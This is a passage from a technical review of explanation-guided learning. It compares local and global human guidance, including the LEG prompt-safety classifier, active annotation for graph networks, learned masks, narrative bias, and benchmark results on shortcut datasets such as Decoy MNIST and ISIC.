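Local guidance takes less human effort if only a fraction of the examples need annotation. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with LEG, a small classifier that detects unsafe requests to a language model. LEG uses multi-task learning, with one part labelling the whole request as safe or unsafe and another marking the unsafe words. Requests without word labels still train the first part.

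The word labels came from the language model GPT-4o-mini instead of people. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each request was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If both answers agreed with the known label, even though one question assumed the opposite, they kept the words that appeared in both. This gave word labels for 66% to 86% of the requests, depending on the dataset. A human expert marked 50 requests from each dataset for comparison and agreed moderately with the model, mostly differing over where a phrase began and ended.

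They then discarded some of the word labels at random and retrained the 86-million-parameter version. The table gives F1 scores for classifying requests and for marking words.

| Requests with word labels | AEGIS 2.0: requests, words | WildGuardMix: requests, words | ToxicChat: requests, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.9, 73.9 | 86.2, 71.8 | 68.2, 54.4 |
| 40% | 86.8, 75.2 | 86.5, 72.5 | 68.1, 57.4 |
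| 60% | 87.0, 76.5 | 87.0, 73.1 | 70.9, 58.8 |
| All available | 86.6, 76.6 | 86.4, 73.3 | 70.4, 59.9 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that labels for about 40% of the requests are sufficient. Labeling more requests does improve the marking of words only slightly. For classifying requests, the share labeled made almost no difference on two of the datasets. The word labels may not have helped classification at all, since the same network trained without them scored 87.4 on AEGIS 2.0, 87.2 on WildGuardMix and 76.6 on ToxicChat, slightly better than LEG on the first two and much better on the third.

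The word labels may help more on unfamiliar data. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, LEG beat the network without word labels in five of six combinations. In the best case, the score on ToxicChat rose from 57.1 to 67.6. The experiment with 20% to 60% coverage tested LEG only on the datasets it was trained on, so it can't show how many labels this benefit requires.

LEG also adds a global signal to the local labels. For each word, a program counts how often it occurs in safe and unsafe contexts in the training data, and computes

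$$\delta = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

If "kill" occurs 90 times in an unsafe context and 10 times in a safe one, $\delta$ is 0.8. Training multiplies the word's loss by $1 + \delta(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss on "kill" in "How to kill someone?" grows by 20% at $p = 0.5$ and by only 0.2% at $p = 0.95$. In "How to kill a computer process?", where the word is harmless, $\delta$ is set to zero, so the counts have no effect. The local label can therefore override the global statistic, which isn't possible with a plain word list.

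Scores were higher with this signal in 22 of 36 comparisons, including 17 of the 24 on unfamiliar data. These comparisons provide little evidence about the value of global human knowledge, because they removed the counts and the factor $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ together, and no person supplied the counts.

### Choosing which examples to annotate

A developer can also try to pick the examples where a correction would help most. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, do this for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. In their method, XIGL, the annotator marks which nodes should count. If $s_j$ is the input gradient for node $j$, the penalty is the irrelevant nodes' share of the total:

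$$\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{irrelevant}} s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

With one relevant node with a gradient of 2 and two irrelevant nodes with gradients of 1, the penalty is $2/6$. Halving all the gradients leaves it at $2/6$, whereas the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty would fall to a quarter of its value. The network therefore cannot reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything.

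Training proceeds in rounds, and each round adds a batch of annotated graphs. Younesian and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these graphs: at random, or by selecting those with the least certain labels, the most evenly spread attributions, or the most concentrated attributions. The last method is based on the idea that networks learn simple shortcuts quickly, so an attribution concentrated on a few nodes may indicate a shortcut.

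The experiments used two datasets. The first contains 1,000 random graphs with 50 nodes, where a small pattern of connected nodes determines the class, and extra purple or cyan nodes reveal the class only in the training data. The second converts handwritten digits into graphs of coloured patches, with two patches whose colour reveals the digit during training. The annotation budget was 100 graphs for the first dataset and 500 for the second, excluding a small initial set. Known correct masks replaced human annotators. The table shows test accuracy averaged over four types of network.

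| Graphs annotated | Random graphs | Digit graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| Chosen at random | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Least certain label | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most evenly spread attributions | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most concentrated attributions | 59.3% | 28.3% |
| All training graphs | 72.6% | 30.0% |

No strategy beat random choice on both datasets. Younesian and colleagues recommend choosing the most concentrated attributions, but on average this was slightly worse than random choice on one dataset and slightly better on the other. Each experiment was run five times, and most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 27 points.

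On the digit graphs, annotating fewer than a fifth of the examples gave most of the gain from annotating all of them, and choosing them at random worked about as well as the special strategies. The random graphs don't allow the same comparison, because the graphs for the networks trained on no masks or all masks had one extra coloured node each, while those for the other networks had between 1 and 25.

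### Learning the masks

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, remove the annotator altogether. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, to produce a mask for each image. The two networks take turns:

1. With the classifier fixed, the masker adjusts its masks so that the classifier recognises the image from the part inside the mask but not from the part outside it. Further penalties keep the masks small and smooth.
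2. With the masker fixed, the classifier learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from inside the mask and 0.3 from outside it. The difference is 0.6, so the masker's main loss is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. The loss falls to zero as the difference approaches 1.

On ordinary photographs, ALIGN was slightly more accurate than the same classifier without mask guidance on two of four datasets (86.9% versus 85.6%, and 82.5% versus 81.8%) and almost the same on the other two. When Hong and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations. In the largest exception, its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training.

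In Hong and colleagues' results, masks from a general-purpose segmentation model gave lower accuracy than no masks on all four photograph datasets, although the paper says such masks improve performance. The segmentation model had no information about the task and often outlined the surroundings instead of the object. The main comparisons do not include a method trained on human masks, so they can't show what ALIGN loses by not using them.

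ALIGN does not use human knowledge in the way the earlier methods do. Its only human inputs are the labels and a general preference for small, smooth masks. On Decoy MNIST, a mask over the grey square would be both small and smooth. If the classifier relied on the square, it would recognise the digit from inside the mask and fail outside it, so the masker's loss would be low and the next step would train the classifier to rely on the square even more.

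### What explanations do to annotators

The experiments above replace people with known masks, word lists or another model, so they don't measure how people react to explanations. Ghai and colleagues studied this with crowd workers who judged whether a customer earned more than $80,000 a year from attributes such as age, education and occupation. Each answer helped train a simple linear classifier, which selected the customers it was least certain about.

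One group saw only the customer's details, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most important features. Each worker answered 20 questions from a model that had just started learning and 20 from one that had learned from 200 correct answers.

Explanations helped people adjust their trust to the quality of the model and let them give richer feedback than a label. But they also required more mental effort and drew people's judgements towards the model's. This influence on judgement matters for any method that asks people to correct an explanation instead of writing their own. Some of the 50 seconds per text that XMD saved could come from annotators accepting highlights they would not have chosen themselves.

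People's knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and their inclination to think hard about problems affected how they responded to explanations. Using a single time estimate for every annotation, as in the count above, therefore ignores differences between annotators and between tasks.

### Narrative bias

The main argument for global explanations is that a person who sees only local ones may miss some of the model's mistakes. In active learning, the model chooses the examples for a person to label, often those it is least certain about. A model that is confidently wrong about a group of cases will not choose them, so the person will not see explanations for them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call the resulting false impression narrative bias.

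Their example has 941 blue points and 100 red ones on a plane. The red points form 25 small clusters in a five-by-five grid, with blue points everywhere else. The classifier starts with five labelled points, which cover only a few of the red clusters, and it labels the other clusters blue with high confidence. It is uncertain only near the edges of the clusters it has already found, so it keeps requesting labels for points there. It soon predicts those labels correctly, and the person providing them may conclude that it works well everywhere.

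In a second paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), the same researchers define the bias after $T$ questions as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the loss on the example shown at step $t$ and $R_T$ is the model's true average loss. If the model is wrong on 5% of the examples shown but on 30% of all cases, the bias is $0.05 - 0.30 = -0.25$. In their experiments, they compare F1 scores instead of losses, which reverses the sign, so a positive value there means that the examples make the model look better than it is.

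### Explanatory guided learning, step by step

Their remedy lets the person choose the examples, with a global explanation as a map of where to look:

1. Train the classifier on the examples labelled so far.
2. Fit a small set of rules that imitates the classifier, usually between 5 and 30 rules.
3. Show each rule to the person, together with the cases it covers and the label it gives them.
4. Ask the person for a case that a rule gets wrong. The person can scan the cases or look for an implausible rule and find a counterexample.
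5. Add the case to the training data with its correct label, and repeat.

A rule from the hepatitis data predicts that patients between 38.5 and 48.5 years old will die if their level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor can judge this rule without reviewing each patient.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the procedure with a simulated supervisor who knew the correct labels. In about 90% of rounds, this supervisor picked the worst rule and then one of its mistakes at random. They compared the procedure with two kinds of active learning and with guided learning, in which a person supplies examples of each class in turn without seeing an explanation. Every method started with five examples and added one in each of 100 rounds. On the red and blue points, the average F1 score was 0.70 with global explanations, 0.55 and 0.52 with the two kinds of active learning, and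 0.47 with guided learning.

The advantage was much less consistent on 15 standard datasets, where the procedure scored best or tied for best on eight. The researchers also made a harder version of each dataset by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters and giving those examples 25 times the usual weight. The procedure was best or tied for best on only seven of these harder versions, although global explanations should be most useful there. On banknotes, for example, it scored 0.77, while one form of active learning scored 0.85.

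The measurements of narrative bias are hard to interpret. The procedure has a strongly negative bias on almost every dataset, but a supervisor who deliberately hands over mistakes will always make the model look bad. For the other methods, values on the harder datasets reach 17.89, although two F1 scores cannot differ by more than 1. On the standard datasets, uncertainty-based active learning made the model look worse than it was in 12 of 15 cases, because it mostly asked about difficult examples. Narrative bias is therefore a danger when a model has large, confident blind spots, but it isn't a general property of local explanations.

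A less careful simulated supervisor, who picked the worst rule only 50% to 80% of the time, did nearly as well. Real supervisors would also have to read the rules and recognise the mistakes, which the simulation did automatically.

The procedure is also limited when a shortcut makes no mistakes on the training images, because there is no counterexample to provide. On Decoy MNIST, such a rule might be "if the square has a shade of 80, predict 7". A person would see at once that the rule is absurd, but would have to create a counterexample by changing the square, as in Teso and Kersting's method, or use a penalty on the explanation.

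### When does a constraint save data?

Human statements can reduce the amount of labelled data needed by ruling out candidate models before training. A standard result in learning theory covers the simple case where a learner picks any of $|\mathcal H|$ candidates that fits all of its training examples, and one of the candidates is correct. With probability $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most $\epsilon$ if the number of training examples is at least

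$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose a text classifier can treat each of 1,000 words as evidence for a label, evidence against it, or irrelevant. There are $3^{1000}$ candidate classifiers, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives about 11,000 examples as a sufficient number. If a person correctly rules out 500 of the words, $3^{500}$ candidates remain and about 5,500 examples are enough.

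In this example, a local constraint can save just as much as a global one, because the classifier is linear and a mask on a single text rules out the same candidates as a global list. With a nonlinear network, a person may have to annotate many examples before the word stops affecting its predictions on all texts.

The statement saves nothing if it excludes only candidate models that the data would have ruled out anyway. If it excludes the correct model, more data cannot correct the error. Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for masks. On data like the training data, a model restricted to part of the relevant region can never do better than the best model that uses all of it, and it does worse if the missing part contains further information about the label.

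The formula also assumes that new examples resemble the training data, so it doesn't explain why guidance helps against shortcuts, which cause errors when the data change.

Popordanoska and colleagues prove a related result for a person who sees only a simplified description of the model. Let $h$ be the trained classifier and $g$ the rules that imitate it, and let $h^*$ and $g^*$ be the correct classifier and its rules. If teaching continues until $g$ and $g^*$ agree everywhere, then

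$$L(h, h^*) \;\le\; L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \;\le\; 2\rho$$

where $L$ is the rate of disagreement and $\rho$ is the worst rate at which rules fail to imitate a classifier. Because there are usually fewer possible sets of rules than possible classifiers, teaching by rules needs fewer examples. The price is a possible error of up to $2\rho$, or 6% if the rules can be wrong about 3% of cases. The theorem assumes an ideal teacher who finds every disagreement between the rules, so it doesn't predict how many examples a person would need.

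### Has one proved better?

Neither kind has proved better in these experiments, because none compares global and local guidance on equal terms. Explanatory guided learning comes closest. It compares global explanations, where the person chose the examples, with methods where the model chose them. But the other methods received only labels, with no corrections to explanations, and the result combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of who chooses the examples. XMD uses the same loss for both kinds of feedback, but on different tasks.

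A fair test would give two groups of annotators the same model, dataset and number of hours. One group would correct single predictions while the other edited a word list or rules. The test would also need to include both shortcuts that a general statement can describe and shortcuts that depend on context, since each type favours one kind of guidance.

Popordanoska and colleagues see global explanations as a supplement to local ones. They suggest that a model should normally choose examples and explain them one at a time, which is easier for the annotator, and switch to a global explanation at intervals, on request, or when further corrections no longer change the model much. They left testing this combination to future work.

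## What do the benchmarks measure, and which methods do best on them?

When researchers plant a shortcut in the training images and mask it exactly, the input-gradient penalty and counterexamples recover nearly all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. On ordinary photographs, the best-scoring methods, GRADIA and RES, often bring heat maps much closer to human masks but raise accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The ranking also depends on the measure, because a method can improve one score while worsening another.

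### The measures on one small image

Suppose an image consists of eight regions in a row. The object covers regions 3 to 5, and a shortcut, such as a coloured patch, covers regions 7 and 8. An explainer returns these attributions, scaled so that the largest is 1:

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
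| Above a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human mask of the object | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask of the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

**Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area that both the highlight and the human mask cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Both cover regions 3 and 4, and together they cover regions 3, 4, 5 and 8, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5.

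**The wrong-reason score**, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced, is the share of the shortcut that the explanation highlights. Here it is 1/2, or 50%. They set the threshold for highlighting at the average attribution over the test set instead of at 0.5.

**The energy-based pointing game (EPG)** needs no threshold. It is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the human mask:

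$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{mask}} a_i^+}{\sum_i a_i^+} = \frac{1.0+0.6+0.2}{3.0} = 0.6$$

where $a_i^+$ is the attribution of region $i$, or zero if that attribution is negative. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, prefer it to IoU because it takes account of how much importance each region gets.

These three scores compare the explanation with a person's annotation, so they measure plausibility. Two others, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are meant to measure faithfulness and need no annotation. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and $r$ is the highlighted part of the input $x$, they are

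$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the whole image, 0.30 with regions 3, 4 and 8 hidden, and 0.85 with only those regions visible. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness means the model relies on the highlighted regions. Lower sufficiency is better, because it means those regions alone are enough to keep the probability high.

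A model that relies only on the patch can do very well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness if its heat map accurately highlights the patch, although the IoU is then zero. Both scores also depend on the size of the highlighted area. Highlighting the whole image gives a sufficiency of exactly zero and usually a high comprehensiveness.

Gao and colleagues describe this effect in two incompatible ways. They say that large highlights raise comprehensiveness for text, but on X-rays of luggage they blame large highlights for the low comprehensiveness of an unguided network, whose heat maps were 84% larger than those of RES and 33% larger than those of GRADIA. Hiding more of an image should normally reduce the model's confidence more, so size is a poor explanation for the network's low score.

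A model whose confidence barely changes when evidence is removed gets a good sufficiency score even if its heat map misses the evidence. In a test on recognising glasses, a network trained with CDEP had a sufficiency of 0.003 and a comprehensiveness of 0.004. Its confidence was almost the same with only the highlighted part visible as with only the rest visible, so the near-perfect sufficiency doesn't show that the heat map found the evidence.

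### The datasets

The most informative datasets follow the design of Decoy MNIST, where a shortcut predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images. Decoy Fashion-MNIST adds Decoy MNIST's grey squares to pictures of ten types of clothing.

Many benign lesions in the ISIC skin images have coloured patches next to them, which create a naturally occurring shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from their main test set, but other shortcuts may remain. The images show only Europeans with lighter skin, so the results may not hold for other people.

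Gao and colleagues use seven datasets with human annotations but no planted shortcut. Three come from ERASER, a collection of text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label.

| Dataset | Task | Human annotation | Training / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | Man or woman in a photograph | Pixel masks | 100 / 700 |
| Scene recognition | Natural or urban scene | Pixel masks | 100 / 700 |
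| Glasses | Face with or without glasses | Outlines of eyes and glasses | 100 / 392 |
| Prohibited items | X-ray with or without a banned object | Bounding boxes | 100 / 5,298 |
| Film reviews (ERASER) | Positive or negative review | Phrases | 1,600 / 200 |
| MultiRC (ERASER) | Whether an answer about a text is correct | Sentences | 24,029 / 4,848 |
| FEVER (ERASER) | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | Sentences | 97,957 / 6,111 |

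In these datasets, the training and test examples come from the same source. If a kitchen in the background helps predict a person's gender in the training photos, it will probably help in the test photos too. A method that stops the model from using the kitchen could therefore lower the model's test accuracy.

### Gao and colleagues' results on images

Gao and colleagues trained every image classifier for 50 passes through the 100 training images and averaged the results of three runs. They computed all heat maps with Grad-CAM. The methods used different networks, so the table groups each method with the unguided version of its network. Each cell gives accuracy and IoU.

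| Network and method | Gender | Scene | Glasses | Prohibited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no guidance | 68.0%, 0.147 | 94.7%, 0.397 | 99.1%, 0.134 | 96.1%, 0.195 |
| ResNet50, GRADIA | 69.5%, 0.243 | 95.2%, 0.378 | 99.0%, 0.375 | 97.4%, 0.213 |
| ResNet50, RES | 69.0%, 0.240 | 95.6%, 0.435 | 99.1%, 0.302 | 96.2%, 0.235 |
| ResNet50, SGT | 64.5%, 0.044 | 93.7%, 0.056 | 99.6%, 0.292 | 96.2%, 0.062 |
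| VGG16, no guidance | 63.7%, 0.058 | 95.3%, 0.191 | 99.6%, 0.299 | 91.7%, 0.147 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM penalty | 62.4%, 0.091 | 95.3%, 0.224 | 99.4%, 0.332 | 95.0%, 0.155 |
| VGG16, CDEP | 62.8%, 0.100 | 93.4%, 0.127 | 99.6%, 0.042 | 95.9%, 0.061 |

Saliency-guided training (SGT) is designed to make gradients less noisy without human masks. Gao and colleagues also tested a self-explaining network guided only by general preferences about explanations. It scored between 59% and 80%, but it was a much simpler network, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well its guidance works.

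On gender classification, GRADIA raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which corresponds to 10 or 11 of the 700 test images. At an accuracy of about 69%, the standard error from the choice of test images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{700}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. Both networks classified the same images, which makes their difference somewhat more certain. But if they disagreed on 100 images, the difference would still have a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging three runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all three use the same test images. The gain could easily be chance.

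The evidence of improvement is better for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold the classifier uses to choose between the two answers. AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.764, with a standard error of only about 0.02. The guided network probably ranked the images better, although this hardly affected its accuracy.

The scene and glasses tasks leave little room for improvement. RES gained 0.9 points on scenes, or about six images, and unguided networks already recognised glasses in at least 99% of cases.

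The X-ray test set is large enough to show smaller effects. GRADIA gained 1.3 points, or about 69 images, which is more than three standard errors even if the two networks never made the same mistake. CDEP with VGG16 had the largest gain in the comparison, 4.2 points, but its IoU fell from 0.147 to 0.061, so closer agreement with the human boxes can't explain the gain. Testing on thousands of images, however, doesn't show how much the results would change with a different 100 training images.

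GRADIA and RES have the best IoU on most tasks in Gao and colleagues' evaluation, partly because they train on Grad-CAM maps and the evaluation also uses Grad-CAM. CDEP trains on a different explainer.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. The text says that RES changed the IoU on X-rays "from 0.195 to 0.101", which would be a decline, while the table of results gives 0.235. Gao and colleagues also report an F1 score for explanations, which combines the share of the highlight that lies inside the mask with the share of the mask that the highlight covers. For one image, it follows from the IoU:

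$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

For the unguided ResNet50 on glasses, the table gives an IoU of 0.134 and an F1 of 0.971. If both were averages over the same images, the F1 could be at most 0.24. The two scores must come from different calculations, so the F1 scores can't confirm the IoU results for images.

### Gao and colleagues' results on text

All the text classifiers build on BERT, a pretrained language model, with various additional layers. Each method learns to mark the evidence and to predict the label:

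- The ERASER pipeline and FRESH extract words or sentences and predict the label from those alone.
- Glockner and colleagues' method does something similar with whole sentences, in a form that allows joint training.
- Carton and colleagues' method flags the important sentences for the classifier without hiding the others.
- Expred uses multi-task learning to find the evidence.

Each cell again gives accuracy and IoU.

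| Layers and method | Film reviews | MultiRC | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+MLP, no guidance | 51.6%, 0.242 | 56.4%, 0.235 | 82.2%, 0.103 |
| BERT+MLP, Glockner and colleagues | 56.4%, 0.541 | 58.7%, 0.409 | 83.5%, 0.672 |
| BERT+LSTM, no guidance | 62.2%, 0.043 | 59.3%, 0.106 | 85.1%, 0.157 |
| BERT+LSTM, ERASER pipeline | 82.6%, 0.598 | 63.9%, 0.448 | 87.4%, 0.679 |
| BERT+LSTM, FRESH | 67.8%, 0.569 | 60.7%, 0.437 | 86.2%, 0.627 |
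| BERT+BERT, no guidance | 75.6%, 0.085 | 62.7%, 0.076 | 87.2%, 0.036 |
| BERT+BERT, Carton and colleagues | 83.4%, 0.585 | 64.7%, 0.473 | 89.3%, 0.707 |
| BERT+GRU+MLP, Expred | 79.4%, 0.639 | 63.8%, 0.447 | 90.3%, 0.696 |

Carton and colleagues' method was the most accurate on film reviews and MultiRC, and Expred on FEVER. The survey's discussion of FEVER describes FRESH as the most accurate, but FRESH ranks behind three other guided methods in the table.

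Guided models were more accurate than unguided models of the same design in all 12 comparisons. Expred has no unguided counterpart, so its lead on FEVER may come partly from its different layers.

The gains on MultiRC and FEVER range from 1.1 to 4.6 points. Those on film reviews are larger, up to 20.4 points, but the test set has only 200 reviews and the unguided models did badly, one of them barely better than chance. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues' linear classifier reached 88.5% on film reviews with the same number of training reviews and no highlighted phrases, which is higher than any model in this table. The tests may have used different reviews, but a gain over such weak models is weak evidence of how much human rationales would help a good one.

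The IoU scores for text are also much higher than those for images, but they measure something different. The text methods learn to output the marked evidence, so their IoU shows how well they reproduce the annotations. For images, the IoU is calculated on a heat map that Grad-CAM computes from the classifier.

### Planted shortcuts and skin lesions

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods, using a small convolutional network on the two decoy datasets and a pretrained VGG16 on ISIC. They averaged the accuracies over five runs. The two ISIC columns use the same cancer images, but the benign lesions have no coloured patches in one column and at least one patch each in the other.

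| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Lesions without patches | Lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| No guidance | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 94.2% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 94.5% |
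| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| HINT variant | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 92.6% |

On Decoy MNIST, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy. The methods differed more on the clothing images. The input-gradient penalty, the influence-function penalty and counterexamples came within two points of the accuracy of a network trained without squares, while the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Grad-CAM may be too coarse for this task, because its map in this network has only 8 × 8 cells, and a cell near the corner can cover both the square and the edge of a garment.

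No method improved accuracy on lesions without patches, but accuracy is not a sensitive measure here. If this test set has the same proportion of benign images as Rieger and colleagues' ISIC data, a classifier that labelled every image benign would score about 81%.

The difference between the last two columns is more informative, because it comes entirely from the benign lesions. The unguided network scored 4.6 points higher when those lesions had patches. If guidance stopped the network from using the patches, the difference should shrink, unless the lesions with patches are also easier for other reasons. It shrank only to 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty, but grew to 6.1 with the input-gradient penalty and to 14.2 with the influence-function penalty. Friedrich and colleagues also conclude that the models still used the patches to some extent.

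### The wrong-reason score depends on the explainer

Friedrich and colleagues measured the wrong-reason score of each network with three explainers. The table shows the results for Decoy MNIST, where a lower score is better.

| Method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
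| Influence-function penalty | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT variant | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

The input-gradient penalty scores best when input gradients provide the explanation, and the Grad-CAM penalty scores best when Grad-CAM does. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the explainer used in training. The penalties also improved the scores with the other explainers, though by less, so they did more than change one kind of heat map.

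Scores from different explainers are not on the same scale. Counterexamples, which use no explainer in the loss, restored full accuracy on Decoy MNIST, but the network still had a wrong-reason score of 36.9% with LIME. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the network relied heavily on the square. The HINT variant had similarly conflicting results. It raised accuracy by almost 18 points, but its wrong-reason score worsened with Grad-CAM, the explainer it trains on.

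On the skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the score measured with Grad-CAM from 35.2% to 0.9%, but the score measured with LIME was still 34.7%, and accuracy did not change. Friedrich and colleagues see the lower scores as evidence that guidance was useful even without a gain in accuracy. But on the same images, the input-gradient penalty cut the score measured with input gradients from 33.2% to 16.6%, while the accuracy gap between lesions with and without patches grew.

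### Faulty masks, few masks and late correction

Real annotators make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the decoy tests with worse feedback. Incomplete masks covered only half of the correct area. Arbitrary masks marked a 5 × 3 rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, touching neither the square nor the relevant part of the digit. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST compared with no guidance.

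| Masks | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Influence function | CDEP | HINT variant | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
| Incomplete | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| Arbitrary | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |

An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so it should have no effect. It had almost none on counterexamples and the input-gradient penalty, but this was not true of CDEP. The influence-function penalty lost 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of 40 across runs, which suggests training collapsed in some runs and worked in others.

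The input-gradient penalty worked even when the mask covered only half of the square, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves. Counterexamples made with this mask were not enough, because half of the original square remained in every new image and still indicated the digit.

Counterexamples also needed the most annotations. The input-gradient penalty overcame the shortcut with a few dozen masks out of 60,000 training images.

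In a final test, Friedrich and colleagues trained the networks for 50 passes without guidance before switching it on. Every method except CDEP and the influence-function penalty could still correct the network. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered. A developer who finds a shortcut in a trained model may be able to correct it without retraining from scratch, at least when the shortcut is as simple as a grey square.

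### Rao and colleagues on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues tested guidance on two standard photo datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. A photo can contain several kinds of object, and the network has to name them all. The annotations are bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than exact outlines but include some background.

They compared four losses. The table shows each loss for the eight-region image, first with the original attributions and then with all the attribution on region 3, which lies inside the object.

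| Loss | What it penalises | Original attributions | Only region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Average distance from the mask | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Low attributions inside the mask | 0.71 | Infinite |
| Squared attribution outside the mask | High attributions outside the mask | 0.74 | 0 |
| Energy loss (EPG with a minus sign) | A low share of attribution inside the mask | −0.60 | −1 |

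The L1 and cross-entropy losses are lowest when the network attributes equal importance to everything in the box, including the background in its corners. The energy loss reaches its minimum of −1 when all the positive attribution is inside the box, regardless of where in the box it falls.

No single model is best at both classification and localisation. Rao and colleagues therefore trained each combination of network, layer and loss with three loss weights, and kept every saved version that no other version beat on all three scores, F1 for classification and EPG and IoU for localisation. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and EPG, which is unsurprising because it optimises EPG directly. L1 mostly gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU. A more independent test used the exact object outlines available for some VOC images. Within the boxes, the energy loss put a larger share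 of the attribution on the object itself than L1 did.

The energy loss was also less sensitive to careless annotation. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the energy loss hardly changed, while results with the L1 loss became clearly worse. With boxes for only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training data, the energy loss improved EPG by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by only 0.3. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

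Guidance at the last convolutional layer improved localisation in every type of network, but guidance at the pixels worked best with B-cos networks, whose design makes the output an exact sum of pixel contributions. A B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7 and an F1 of 79.4%, compared with 55.8 and 69.0% for an ordinary network. Guiding a middle layer instead of the pixels gave similar pixel-level heat maps and made training 1.7 times faster.

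Better localisation usually meant slightly worse classification. In both the training and test photographs, a person is a useful clue that there may be a bicycle, and a network that uses only the bicycle itself loses that clue. There were exceptions. One type of network improved on both measures, gaining 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1.

Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100 to test guidance when the background can be a misleading clue. In the dataset's training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but the test images also include the opposite combinations. With bounding boxes for 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised a B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1% and its overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

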